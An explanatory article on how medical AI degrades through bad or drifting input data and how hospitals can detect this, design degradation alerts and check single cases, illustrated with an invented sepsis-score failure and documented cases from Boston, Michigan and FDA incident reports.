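# Warning operators when medical AI degrades: detecting poor input data and designing the alerts

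## What does it mean for medical AI to degrade, and who needs to know?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence to estimate a patient's risk of an illness from the health record, to find abnormalities on scans and heart tracings and, more recently, to draft notes and answer questions in ordinary language. Developers build and test this software on data from particular places and years. Afterwards, patients, equipment, treatments and disease codes change, and data connections sometimes break. The software can then become less accurate while its screens look the same. Monitoring is meant to catch this. People or programs check the data and results, and when a check fails, they alert someone who can act.

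An invented hospital uses software that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from pulse, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and a handful of blood tests, including lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. At 02:10 on a Sunday, the link that carries results from the laboratory to the health record stops working. The laboratory still analyses samples. The bedside monitors still send readings, so the score keeps updating. When a blood test is missing, the developers programmed the software to use the patient's last result from the past 24 hours or, if there is none, a typical healthy value.

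A 71-year-old woman reaches the ward at 04:00 with a fever. Her lactate is 4.6 millimoles per litre, more than twice the usual upper limit, but the result never leaves the laboratory. The software fills in 1.2 for the missing result and displays a risk of 8%. With the true value it would have displayed 31%, enough to trigger the ward's alarm, which sounds at 20%. The screen shows that the software calculated the risk at 04:15, but not how old the data are.

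### From the source of the data to the decision

That 8% came at the end of a chain that starts at a source, which may be a bedside sensor, a scanner, a laboratory analyser, or a person typing into the record. A sensor can slip off, and a nurse can enter a weight in pounds where the form expects kilograms. Other faults at the source develop slowly. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of a working group hosted by the UK's medical device regulator. One of its examples is the light box that opticians use for eye tests. The bulb dims over the years, so the recorded vision shifts even though nobody's eyes have changed.

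The data pipeline is the software between the source and the model. It carries values into the record, translates codes and units, and fills gaps. The invented failure happened here, when the link stopped and the rule for filling gaps then hid the stoppage. A pipeline can also fail with every link running, for instance if the laboratory renames a test and the model's software still looks for the old name. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in use at Stanford Health Care that puts such faults in their own category, "system integrity", which covers downtime, runtime errors and the unintended effects of changes in neighbouring computer systems.

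Some medical models are locked, which the US Food and Drug Administration's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines as always giving the same output for the same input and not changing with use. A locked model goes wrong because the patients or the medical practice around it have changed. With generative tools, the supplier may also change the model itself. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, cite an early example in which researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology examination twice, several months apart, and got different answers to 25.5% of the questions. That figure measures how often the answers changed, not whether they got worse. Some of the change may come from the randomness in how such models choose words, and OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4.

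The display can also introduce faults, such as failing to refresh or showing a result for the wrong patient. A clinician may then make a bad decision even when the software works as intended. One reason is automation bias, which means relying too much on an automated result at the expense of one's own judgment. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) illustrates it with a hypothetical case. A radiographer notices an abnormality on a child's head scan but does not flag it, assuming that an AI triage tool will move urgent scans up the queue. The tool was not designed for children, and the report comes several hours late.

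### Bad data, changed data and worse results

Four terms keep these failures apart.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input data quality | How complete, correct, current and suitable the data reaching the model are for its validated use | Yesterday's lactate stands in for today's |
| Performance degradation | A fall in how well the system does its clinical task, measured against what validation showed | A tool that found 90 of every 100 brain bleeds at validation now finds 78 |
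| Data drift | A change over time in the distribution of the model's inputs | A hospital opens a geriatric unit, and the average age of its inpatients rises |
| Concept drift | A change in the relation between the inputs and the condition the model predicts | After a revision of diagnostic criteria, the same blood sugar counts as diabetes |

The word "suitable" matters in the first row because the child's head scan may have been sharp, complete and minutes old, but it was still poor input for a tool built for adults.

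In symbols, let X stand for the inputs and Y for the condition. Data drift is a change in P(X), the frequency with which each combination of inputs turns up. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of the condition given those inputs. Performance needs one more ingredient, a measure m of how well the model does its job. Guan and colleagues write degradation as

m(now) < m(validation) − δ,

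where δ is a margin that the monitoring team fixes beforehand. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, use a similar margin, which they tie to the smallest drop that matters clinically. They want hospitals to run the test for changed data and the test for lost performance as two separate tests.

Computing m requires a reference standard, the best available determination of the true answer. For imaging, the Royal College of Radiologists prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome, and accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging as substitutes. The true answer may arrive weeks late or never, which is why so much monitoring is based on the inputs.

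Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 100 in 1,000 patients have sepsis. It flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the 900 who do not have sepsis, so its positive predictive value is 80/170, or 47%. On a ward where 20 in 1,000 have sepsis, the same tool correctly flags 16 patients and wrongly flags 98, so its positive predictive value falls to 14%.

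A tool that displays a probability also needs to be well calibrated, meaning that about 20 in 100 of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk should turn out to have the condition. Calibration can fail even when the tool still ranks sicker patients above healthier ones, an ability called discrimination.

Poor input data quality, data drift and performance degradation often occur together, but each can occur alone. Suppose fluid from a drip contaminates one man's blood sample, and the tool gives him a wrong score that may harm him. One such error among 20,000 scores that month would not detectably change the distribution of inputs or the tool's sensitivity.

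The geriatric unit is a case of drift alone, provided that the staff measure everything correctly and the validation study included enough older patients. The model may still rank patients as well as before. But Rotalinti and colleagues point out that this kind of data drift can greatly change the number of patients whose risk exceeds a treatment threshold. The ward therefore gets more alarms, even though the model is unchanged and still accurate.

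A model's performance can degrade even when its inputs are clean and stable. If a vaccine halves deaths from an infection, patients may arrive with the same ages and oxygen levels as before, but fewer of them die. A model that predicts risk of death without taking vaccination as an input keeps producing the old estimates, which are now too high. Calibration can worsen this way for years. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models of acute kidney injury over nine years, in which discrimination stayed stable but calibration got worse. In that study, both the relation between predictors and outcome and the frequency of kidney injury had changed.

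A change in how common a condition is, which statisticians call label shift or target drift, does not fit neatly into any one of the definitions. If patients with sepsis look just as they did before but there are more of them, both P(X) and P(Y | X) change. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which may underestimate risk at a hospital where 20% do. The odds of sepsis are 1 to 9 at the first hospital and 1 to 4 at the second, which is 2.25 times as high, so a patient at the second hospital with a displayed risk of 30% has a true risk of about 49%. The model still ranks the patients in the same order.

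All this limits what anyone can infer from a single signal. Concept drift can lower performance, but changed inputs or a changed frequency of disease can produce the same drop, as Rotalinti and colleagues note. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* says that stable distributions do not rule out a shift, and conjectures that the different kinds of shift occur together more often than not.

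Sources also define "drift" differently. *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies*, a guide from Britain's NHS for organisations that adopt such tools, uses it to mean a decline in performance, while Rotalinti and colleagues use it for any change in the data or the model. A "drift detected" message is therefore of little use unless the sender specifies what has changed.

### Alerts about the patient and alerts about the software

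A clinical alert warns of a problem with the patient, such as a high risk of sepsis, while a degradation alert warns that the software or its data may be unreliable. A clinical alert sends a nurse to the bedside, but a degradation alert should make her distrust a number and send someone else to find a broken link. Degraded software can also suppress clinical alerts. On the invented ward, the feverish woman's alarm stays silent, so she looks stable to the night staff.

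Degradation alerts can fail in two ways. A false warning is one that someone receives when nothing that matters is wrong. A missed degradation is a real loss of input data quality or performance that raises no alert, as on that Sunday. Degradation alerts, like clinical ones, have a positive predictive value, and if real faults are rare, even a good detector will produce mostly false warnings. People who receive many alerts, especially false ones, respond to them less. This alert fatigue can spread between clinical and degradation alerts if both use the same channel. A channel is the route by which an alert reaches its recipient, such as a label beside the result, a banner, a page, or a ticket in the IT department's queue.

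Software can look for a fault in one case, such as the contaminated blood sample, by running an input-quality check, which tests that patient's data before showing a result. To detect a change across many cases, such as the dead laboratory link, it can track a statistic over time and raise a signal when the statistic passes a control limit. In the invented hospital, an input-quality check could have found that the woman's lactate was missing and withheld the score. The count of laboratory results reaching the record would have fallen from perhaps 140 an hour to none, and an engineer could have known about the failure by 03:10.

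Guan and colleagues draw a similar distinction between anomalies in single inputs, which cause sudden "hard" failures, and shifts in the whole distribution, which cause gradual "soft" ones. The laboratory link doesn't fit this pairing, because it failed suddenly but affected everyone. Their formal definition of an anomaly, an input outside anything the training data covered, would also exclude the woman's lactate, because 1.2 is one of the most ordinary values the model receives. Their informal list of anomalies does include missing results and default placeholders, but a program can only recognise a placeholder if the pipeline recorded inserting it.

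Checks on single cases and checks across many cases catch different problems, so neither can replace the other. When an update to a mammography system tripled the share of women whom an AI tool flagged for recall, the change was visible in the recall rate but not in any one image. An average hides a single child among thousands of adults, and Dolin and colleagues warn that it can also hide a decline in a whole subgroup of patients. Some methods try to check at both levels. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) presents one for software that looks for brain bleeds. The method estimates how uncertain each prediction is, gives the clinician a signal on that scan, and also tracks the tool's performance after the hospital has adopted it.

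### Three kinds of operator

An operator is anyone who must act on a warning about the software, including people who don't read its results. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) similarly counts administrators and the people who maintain a device among its users.

The clinician treating the patient can disregard a result, repeat a test or call the laboratory. She can also use the fallback, meaning whatever clinicians use when the AI result is unavailable, which for sepsis might be a paper checklist of vital signs. But she cannot repair the data feed, and she cannot easily tell from one odd score whether the fault affects other patients too. Dolin and colleagues argue that by the time clinicians notice a decline in the AI's performance, patients may already have been seriously harmed.

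The hospital team can see how a tool performs across patients. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations where a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional share responsibility for each model. Such a team can repair a data feed or suspend the tool. Suspending it puts every clinician back on the fallback at once, so teams usually respond in steps. In an illustration from the Royal College of Radiologists, the rate at which radiologists and an AI tool disagree about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, and the department reviews the affected cases and monitors the tool more closely until it knows why. At Stanford, Keyes and colleagues ask that each monitoring plan specify the metrics, when to review them, who is responsible and what action to take. However, IHI reports that most health systems lack the staff and money for comprehensive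 monitoring.

The manufacturer can correct the model by recalibrating it, retraining it or issuing a new version. It may also have dozens of customer sites, whose shared findings can help it tell one hospital's broken link from a defect in the product. The manufacturer could not have restarted the laboratory link that Sunday, but it could remove the rule that filled the gap with a healthy value and show the age of the data beside the score.

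One fault therefore requires several messages. The nurse needs to know within minutes that the score lacks today's blood tests and that she should not rely on it. The engineer on call needs the name of the link and the time it stopped. The manufacturer can wait until Monday, but it needs to know that for hours its software displayed a risk of 8% for a woman whose lactate result it had never received, a detail that neither the nurse nor the engineer would think to pass on.

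## How do the inputs go wrong, and why do users not notice?

A broken laboratory link is one of the simpler faults, because the data stop arriving and somebody can count what is missing. In many other faults, the data keep arriving and only their timing, meaning or accuracy changes.

### From the patient to the model

Missing values do harm mainly through what the software substitutes for them, like the typical lactate in the invented hospital. Late values are harder to notice. Suppose a nurse takes a temperature at 08:00 and enters it at 14:00, recording the time as 08:00. Anyone who reads the record a month later will see a temperature at 08:00, but software that calculated a risk at 10:00 did not have it.

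A mix-up of units can produce an absurd number or a believable one. A creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function) of 1.0 milligram per decilitre equals 88 micromoles per litre. If the 88 is recorded as milligrams per decilitre, a simple limit on allowed values would catch the mistake, because no living patient has a level that high. But if a patient who weighs 154 pounds (70 kilograms) is recorded as weighing 154 kilograms, such a limit would miss the mistake, because some patients do weigh that much. A changed code, such as a renamed laboratory test, tends to leave a blank rather than a wrong number.

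FDA's draft guidance lists missing values, duplicate records and data type mismatches as examples of corruption in the data pipeline. If a hospital merges two record systems and copies every admission twice, a patient with two admissions in the past year appears to have four, and a model that counts admissions will overstate her risk. A type mismatch occurs when text arrives where the software needs a number. Laboratories often report a very low result as "<5", and a program that accepts only digits may discard it, leaving a reassuring result missing from the data.

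Other faults occur during measurement. A patient may move in the scanner, or a technician may put an electrode in the wrong place. For a language model, the equivalent is a false statement in the text it receives. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites studies in which fabricated clinical facts substantially changed such models' output.

New equipment or reagents can shift every measurement a little, even when staff do everything correctly. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (Li and Plebani, 2026) lists new analysers and new batches of reagents (the chemicals analysers use) among the causes. Li and Plebani also note that a model developed on one laboratory method may do worse on another, even if the test has the same name and unit. If a new reagent adds 0.2 to every lactate result, a patient whose condition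 hasn't changed goes from 1.9 to 2.1, above the usual upper limit.

Patients and medical practice usually change more slowly. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, in which models that predict in-hospital deaths stayed effective for more than a year after training but gradually declined.

| What goes wrong | How soon it appears | Trace in the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
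| Missing or late values | Within minutes if a link stops; from the first day if live data arrive later than the test data did | Fewer results an hour, more filled-in values, longer gaps between measurement and arrival |
| Changed units or codes | On the day of the change, or gradually if old records keep the old code | A jump in one average, or an old code that dies out while an unknown one appears |
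| Duplicates and type mismatches | Usually on the day of a merger or upgrade | More records than events; text in number fields |
| Poor acquisition | One patient at a time | Flaws in that image or tracing, and almost nothing in the totals |
| New scanner, analyser or reagent | On the first day of use | A step at one site or on one machine |
| Changed patients or practice | Weeks in an epidemic, otherwise months or years | Slow movement in several inputs, or none if only the relation between inputs and disease has changed |

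### Reminders that stopped in Boston

Some of the fullest accounts of silent failure concern hand-written rules rather than models that learned from data. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a rule about amiodarone, a heart drug that can make the thyroid gland under- or overactive. If a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year, the record system reminded the doctor to order one. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes how the rule failed silently after the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099 in November 2009 and nobody updated the rule.

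For a year the change had no visible effect. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so their doctors still got reminders, and new patients did not qualify for one until they had taken the drug for twelve months. After that, the daily number of reminders fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped treatment and patients with the new code took their place. In February 2013 Adam Wright happened to use this reminder to demonstrate the system. It failed to appear for several test patients, and the hospital fixed it the next day. Doctors received 23,519 reminders during the fault instead of the projected 33,293, so about 29% were missing. The number of patients affected is smaller than the number of missing reminders, because one patient can trigger the same reminder many times.

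The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and inspected the graphs by eye. They found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had failed for 850 days between 2009 and 2011. Somebody, apparently by accident, had added conditions on sex and smoking status to the rule without specifying which sex or smoking status should count. The software treated both conditions as false for every child. Somebody later removed them, and the reminders resumed. Neither edit appeared in the log where staff had to record changes, and the researchers could reconstruct the fault only from old backup tapes. They estimate that doctors did not receive 176,708 reminders. Lead reminders for children aged one, three and four continued as usual, so a doctor who saw children of all ages would still have seen them regularly.

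Users noticed faults much faster when they produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, the system recommended mammograms and cervical smears for a healthy two-month-old boy, and many users reported the problem immediately. In another case, a server restart disrupted an outside service that classified drugs, and doctors began to receive reminders to prescribe aspirin or similar drugs to heart patients who already took them. Users complained almost at once, but the hospital still took 19 days to fix the problem, and doctors received about 70,000 unnecessary reminders before then.

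In 2020, alerts from one sepsis model more than doubled in the weeks after the first Covid-19 admissions, because the model could not easily distinguish the viral infection from bacterial sepsis. A Michigan hospital switched off its sepsis model that year after spurious alerts. The patients had changed, though no data feed had broken, and the extra alerts were hard for staff to miss.

The Boston cases come from one hospital and a record system it has since replaced. Abrupt faults are also easier to spot on graphs than gradual ones, and the slow decline in amiodarone reminders would have been easy to miss. But similar faults occur elsewhere. Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital computing, and 27 of the 29 who replied had experienced at least one malfunction. Eighteen had seen malfunctions after changes to codes or data fields.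 People who had experienced malfunctions may have been more likely to reply, however. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns across organisations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) added nine cases involving the codes for how a drug enters the body, some of which produced false alerts while others suppressed real ones.

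A changed code could be even harder to notice in a learned model than it was in these rules. If the code for amiodarone changes, a rule that depends on it stops producing reminders, and the drop is visible in the reminder counts. A model with amiodarone among hundreds of inputs would still display a score, but the score would be slightly different because the model would treat the patient as not taking the drug.

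### Late data in Michigan

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) worked out how much of a model's lost performance came from changes in data handling and how much from changes in patients and care. Their model, at University of Michigan Health, estimated each inpatient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. They developed it on a research database that typically received its data between one day and one week late. Daily use requires fresher data, so the team built a feed with a delay of less than eight hours and ran the model on it for 26,864 hospital stays between July 2020 and June 2021.

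The slow database eventually caught up, so the researchers could score the same year twice, once from the live data and once from the fuller version that arrived later. With m for performance, as before, this gives two differences:

effect of changed patients and care = m(research data, 2019–20) − m(research data, 2020–21)

effect of changed data handling = m(research data, 2020–21) − m(live data, 2020–21)

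Their sum is the whole gap between the test year and the live year.

The model's ability to rank patients by risk barely changed, but its predicted probabilities moved further from the truth. The probability that it ranked a randomly chosen infected patient above a randomly chosen uninfected one fell from 0.778 to 0.767, well within the statistical uncertainty. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for infection, 0 for none), worsened from 0.163 to 0.189, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Ötles and colleagues attribute the performance gap mainly to data handling, even though the live year fell in the middle of a pandemic.

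This is one model at one hospital, and changes in patients over a year can have a small net effect because several of them cancel out. Still, the loss was there from the first day of live use, and only a planned comparison could reveal it. No clinician saw the scores, so nobody could have complained. A hospital that compares a new tool only with the tool's own first months would never find such a loss, because the baseline already includes it.

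### Why the people using the software miss it

A model returns a number between 0 and 100% for any set of inputs in the right format, so the 8% on the hypothetical ward looked like any other score. A missing alert is even harder to notice, because the doctor sees no number to question and would have to remember which reminder should have appeared.

FDA gives two further reasons in its draft guidance. One is that people have little continuing contact with a device that is part of a highly automated process, so they have fewer chances to see that something has changed. For example, when a triage tool reorders a radiologist's reading list, she sees the list but not the calculation behind it.

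Users also miss errors in predictions about the future because the person who sees the score may not learn the outcome. A ward doctor reads that a patient's risk of readmission is 6% and sends him home. Three weeks later the patient arrives at another hospital's emergency department, where nobody knows about the score. Even if the ward doctor heard about the readmission, it would not prove the score wrong, because 6 in every 100 such patients should be readmitted.

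The same problem of small numbers affects tools whose errors come to light quickly. A radiologist who sees ten brain bleeds a month can learn very little from one month's cases about whether her tool still finds 90 of every 100 bleeds, as it did at validation, or now finds only 78. She should expect one miss a month from the healthy tool and about two from the degraded one. But by chance, the healthy tool will miss two or more in about 26% of months, and the degraded tool will miss one or none in about 32%.

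Automation bias also makes errors harder for users to notice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations of the AI's results did not significantly protect them. They also describe a more recent study of a language model in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. Some clinicians may have reached the same plan on their own, so this does not prove that they overlooked 67 errors. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse events linked to the tool. Neither Kenyan study involved a tool whose input data had degraded, but the first suggests that having a clinician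 present does not reliably stop harmful recommendations.

### What incident reports can count

Users do not report faults they do not notice, which limits what official databases can contain. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, and about malfunctions likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties, and patients and clinicians can file reports voluntarily.

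Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 such reports on machine-learning devices, dating from 2015 to October 2021. Of these, 218 (82%) concerned the acquisition of data, but only 15 involved data that arrived with errors, such as images with artefacts or with parts cut off. In the other 203, the device captured no data at all, mostly because of mechanical faults and other breakdowns. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Actual harm was described in 43 reports (16%), and more than half of these cases consisted of extra exposure to X-rays, often because staff had to repeat a scan.

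Mistakes in using a device made up only 18 of the 266 events, but 10 of the 18 harmed someone. In one, a user used their own settings for a heart ultrasound instead of the manufacturer's. The scan did not show a badly leaking valve, and the patient later died, though nobody could establish how much the delay in treatment contributed.

Later analyses of the same database disagree on how many AI reports it holds. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 from 2010 to 2023. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counts 489, for 36 devices, including 30 injuries and one death. The counts differ partly because researchers have to decide for themselves which devices use AI. A blood glucose monitor accounts for 275 of the 943 reports, but the analysis of 266 reports left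 out glucose meters because their approval documents gave no sign of machine learning.

A few products dominate whichever list one uses. In Babic and colleagues' table, the four largest of 20 product codes account for 82% of the reports, which does not support their statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%. All 943 reports omit the location of the event, and 32% omit the date, so nobody can use them to check whether a cluster of errors followed an update at one hospital. Both deaths in this set turned out to be unrelated to the device.

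The reporting forms are poorly suited to recording gradual degradation. Babic and colleagues argue that neither data drift nor concept drift matches what FDA usually means by a malfunction. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sorts reports into 27 broad categories of device problem, one of which covers software, including AI. A drifting model and an ordinary programming error could easily end up in the same category.

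Recalls may also miss slow decline. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 devices, 60 of which had a total of 182 recall events, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. That timing suggests faults present at launch more than slow decline, although slow decline may rarely lead to a recall.

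These sources can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* makes this point about the FDA database, citing under-reporting and incomplete descriptions. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that nobody knows how many times the devices were used, and that the reports rarely separate the AI from the hardware, data transfer and users around it. According to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (2024), people may not report a problem with a medical device because they don't connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work where reporting is not the custom.

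The first of those reasons applies especially to slow decline. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research on a model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationwide, whose positive predictive value fell over time as its false positives increased. Probably no single patient's case would have prompted anyone to file a report.

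## How can software check a single case before showing a result?

Users seldom notice bad data, so developers can program the software to check each case before showing a result. These input-quality checks range from simple rules that a nurse could apply by hand to harder tests that need a statistical description of the model's training data.

### Rules for numbers

For the lactate result in the invented sepsis tool, the basic rules might look like this.

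| Check | Rule for lactate | A fault it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | The record contains a result | A filled-in value, if the check runs after the gap-filling step |
| Type | The result is a number, or a form such as "<0.5" that the software can interpret | A number typed into the wrong field |
| Range | The result lies between 0.1 and 35 | 1.2 in place of 4.6 |
| Unit | The result carries the label "mmol/L" | A wrong label on a believable number |
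| Age | The blood left the patient's arm less than six hours ago | A fresh sample from the wrong patient |

The presence check has to run before the pipeline fills in missing values. Otherwise it would accept the 1.2 that the pipeline substituted for the feverish woman's missing lactate.

Even then, a missing lactate is a poor reason for a warning, because doctors don't order the test for most patients. Comparing results with orders works better. If a nurse sent blood to the laboratory an hour ago and nothing has come back, a result is overdue. For the feverish woman, that rule would not have raised a flag until after 05:00, but until then the screen could have shown that her lactate was pending.

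Range limits should exclude only values that no living patient could have. A lactate of 15 millimoles per litre is rare and very dangerous, and a tool that rejected it would give no result for one of the sickest people in the hospital. Units need their own check. A healthy lactate of 1.2 millimoles per litre is about 11 milligrams per decilitre, and software that ignored the unit could read it as 11 millimoles per litre, which would suggest a patient close to death.

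The age limit for an input depends on how fast the quantity changes. A pulse is out of date within minutes, whereas an adult's height is good for years. In the invented example, the developers allowed lactate results up to 24 hours old, which is generous for a substance whose level can double in a few hours. The software should measure a result's age from when the nurse draws the blood, since a delayed result may be long out of date by the time it reaches the record.

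A presence check can also be too strict. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* compares two programs that look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. IDx-DR needs two photographs of each eye, which is a problem for a patient who has only one eye, while RetCAD accepts one to eight photographs. Missing images prevented IDx-DR from analyzing 7.8% of patients and RetCAD from analyzing 5.7%.

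Some mismatches pass every rule in the table. In FDA's example, a hospital and a manufacturer both have a field named "sex", but one uses it for sex at birth and the other for the patient's own description. Only a written definition, agreed at installation, can prevent this kind of mismatch.

Consistency checks compare values with one another. For example, the lower blood pressure figure cannot exceed the upper one, and a patient cannot leave hospital before arriving. If the patient weighed 71 kilograms at the last visit, a check against that weight would catch the 154 pounds recorded as 154 kilograms. Comparing the patient's date of birth with the ages for which the manufacturer validated the tool would have stopped the child's head scan in the Royal College of Radiologists' example. That check takes almost no effort, provided the date of birth is sent with the scan.

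### Heart tracings and images

An electrocardiogram (ECG) consists of hundreds of voltage readings a second, which can't be judged individually, so software calculates a signal-quality index, a number that summarises how far a stretch of the tracing can be trusted. Some indices detect obvious faults, such as a flat line from a loose electrode or peaks cut off at the recorder's maximum. Others measure how much of the signal's energy lies at the frequencies typical of a heartbeat, because muscle tremor and mains interference add energy at other frequencies.

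Another common method runs two different beat-detection programs on the same tracing and compares their answers. On a clean signal they agree. Suppose that in ten seconds of a noisy tracing one program finds 12 beats, the other finds 20, and only 11 of these coincide. The index is the number of beats that both found divided by the number that either found:

11 / (12 + 20 − 11) = 11/21 = 52%

A developer who required 90% would reject this stretch. The software can check the pulse wave from a finger sensor by comparing the pulse rate with the heart rate from the ECG, or by comparing each wave with the patient's average wave.

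That last comparison can fail in atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, because the irregular heartbeat itself makes the waves vary in size and spacing. An index that gives higher scores to regular waves will score such a patient low, and the software may then discard the tracing that shows the disease.

Image checks also range from simple measurements to trained models. A program can measure brightness directly and estimate blur from how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. For harder judgments, developers train an image-quality classifier, a model that learns from pictures people have sorted into usable and unusable. Some classifiers also return a reason, such as blur or poor lighting, so a patient who photographs a rash at home knows what to change.

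The people who sort the images decide which ones count as unusable. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026), two experienced assessors scored each retinal photograph from 1 (perfect) to 3 (too flawed to grade). When they disagreed about whether an image was gradable, the researchers counted it as ungradable. Counting those images as gradable would have lowered the rejection rate. FDA's draft guidance asks manufacturers to describe any quality criteria they use, including those from other companies, and to explain how the criteria suit the intended patients and setting.

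### Inputs unlike the training data

An image can be sharp and a set of blood results complete, yet still look like nothing in the training data. To detect this, the software needs a measure of how unusual a whole case is. A widely used one is the Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician who introduced it in the 1930s. It measures how far a case lies from the average case and takes account of which inputs normally rise and fall together:

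D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the patient's values, μ is the list of averages in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each input varies and how closely each pair moves together. With only two inputs, the formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the patient's distances from each average, counted in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the inputs.

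Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and haematocrit is the share of the blood's volume that red cells occupy. Suppose that in the training data haemoglobin averages 13 grams per decilitre with a standard deviation of 2, haematocrit averages 39% with a standard deviation of 6, and the two are closely correlated (r = 0.95).

An anaemic patient has a haemoglobin of 9 and a haematocrit of 27%, each two standard deviations below average. Her D² is (4 − 7.6 + 4)/0.0975, or about 4.1. A second patient has a haemoglobin of 11, one standard deviation below average, and a haematocrit of 45%, one standard deviation above. His D² is (1 + 1.9 + 1)/0.0975, or 40.

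Each of the man's values is closer to average than the woman's, and no range check would flag either of his. But the combination is highly implausible, and the most likely explanation is an error in one of the values. If both inputs follow a bell curve, D² exceeds 9.2 in only 1 of every 100 genuine cases. A limit of 9.2 would allow the woman's case through but stop the man's.

An image has too many pixels for this to work directly, so developers usually compute the distance from the few hundred numbers that a neural network condenses the image into. The method also assumes that the training cases cluster around one average. If half of them are newborns with a pulse near 140 and half are adults with a pulse near 75, the average is about 108. A patient with a pulse of 108 then looks typical, although hardly anyone in the training data had a pulse near that.

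Even a perfect measure of how unusual an input is would not measure the model's error. The distance depends on P(X), how often such inputs occur, whereas the model's accuracy depends on whether it has learned P(Y | X), how likely each outcome is given those inputs. A very large brain bleed may be unlike anything in the training scans and still be easy to detect. A patient may also be unusual in an input that hardly affects the score.

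Familiar inputs can mislead the model just as easily, as the filled-in lactate did on the invented ward. A scan with a small bleed beside the skull can look like thousands of normal scans, which is why the model misses it. Clinicians also cannot rely on the model's confidence to reveal the problem, because Guan and colleagues warn that a single extreme laboratory result or unreadable image can lead to a confident wrong prediction.

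### What the software can do when a check fails

Asking for a repeat works best when the patient is still present and the fault is easy to correct. A nurse can reattach an electrode in seconds, but a second CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation. A repeat does not help when the patient's own condition causes the fault, such as a cataract that clouds every photograph of the retina.

The software can instead show the result with a caveat. Clinicians still get the information, but the caveat protects patients only if someone reads it and acts differently. Automation bias inclines clinicians to trust the result anyway, so a caveat is a weak safeguard against a serious fault.

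Filling in a missing value and saying so is reasonable when the value hardly matters. The software can check this by calculating the score several times with different plausible values. For the feverish woman, a healthy lactate and a high one put the risk on opposite sides of the ward's alarm threshold, so the decision depends on the missing test and the tool should not display a single number. For a patient whose risk ranges only from 3% to 6%, the missing value does not affect the alarm.

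Withholding the result is the safest response to data that the software cannot interpret, but only if clinicians notice it is missing and have a fallback. On a screen full of numbers, a blank space can be mistaken for a reassuring result. In its draft, FDA asks manufacturers to explain in the labelling how lost inputs may affect a device that cannot produce an output without them.

### Answering fewer cases

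A tool that withholds its doubtful results will usually be more accurate on the rest. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans ranked by a quality score, the software misjudges 3% of the best 600, 8% of the next 250 and 30% of the worst 150. Clinicians without the software would misjudge 10% of any group.

| Scans the software answers | Its errors | Its accuracy on those scans | Total errors, with clinicians judging the rest |
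| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 83 | 91.7% | 83 |
| 850 | 38 | 95.5% | 53 |
| 600 | 18 | 97.0% | 58 |

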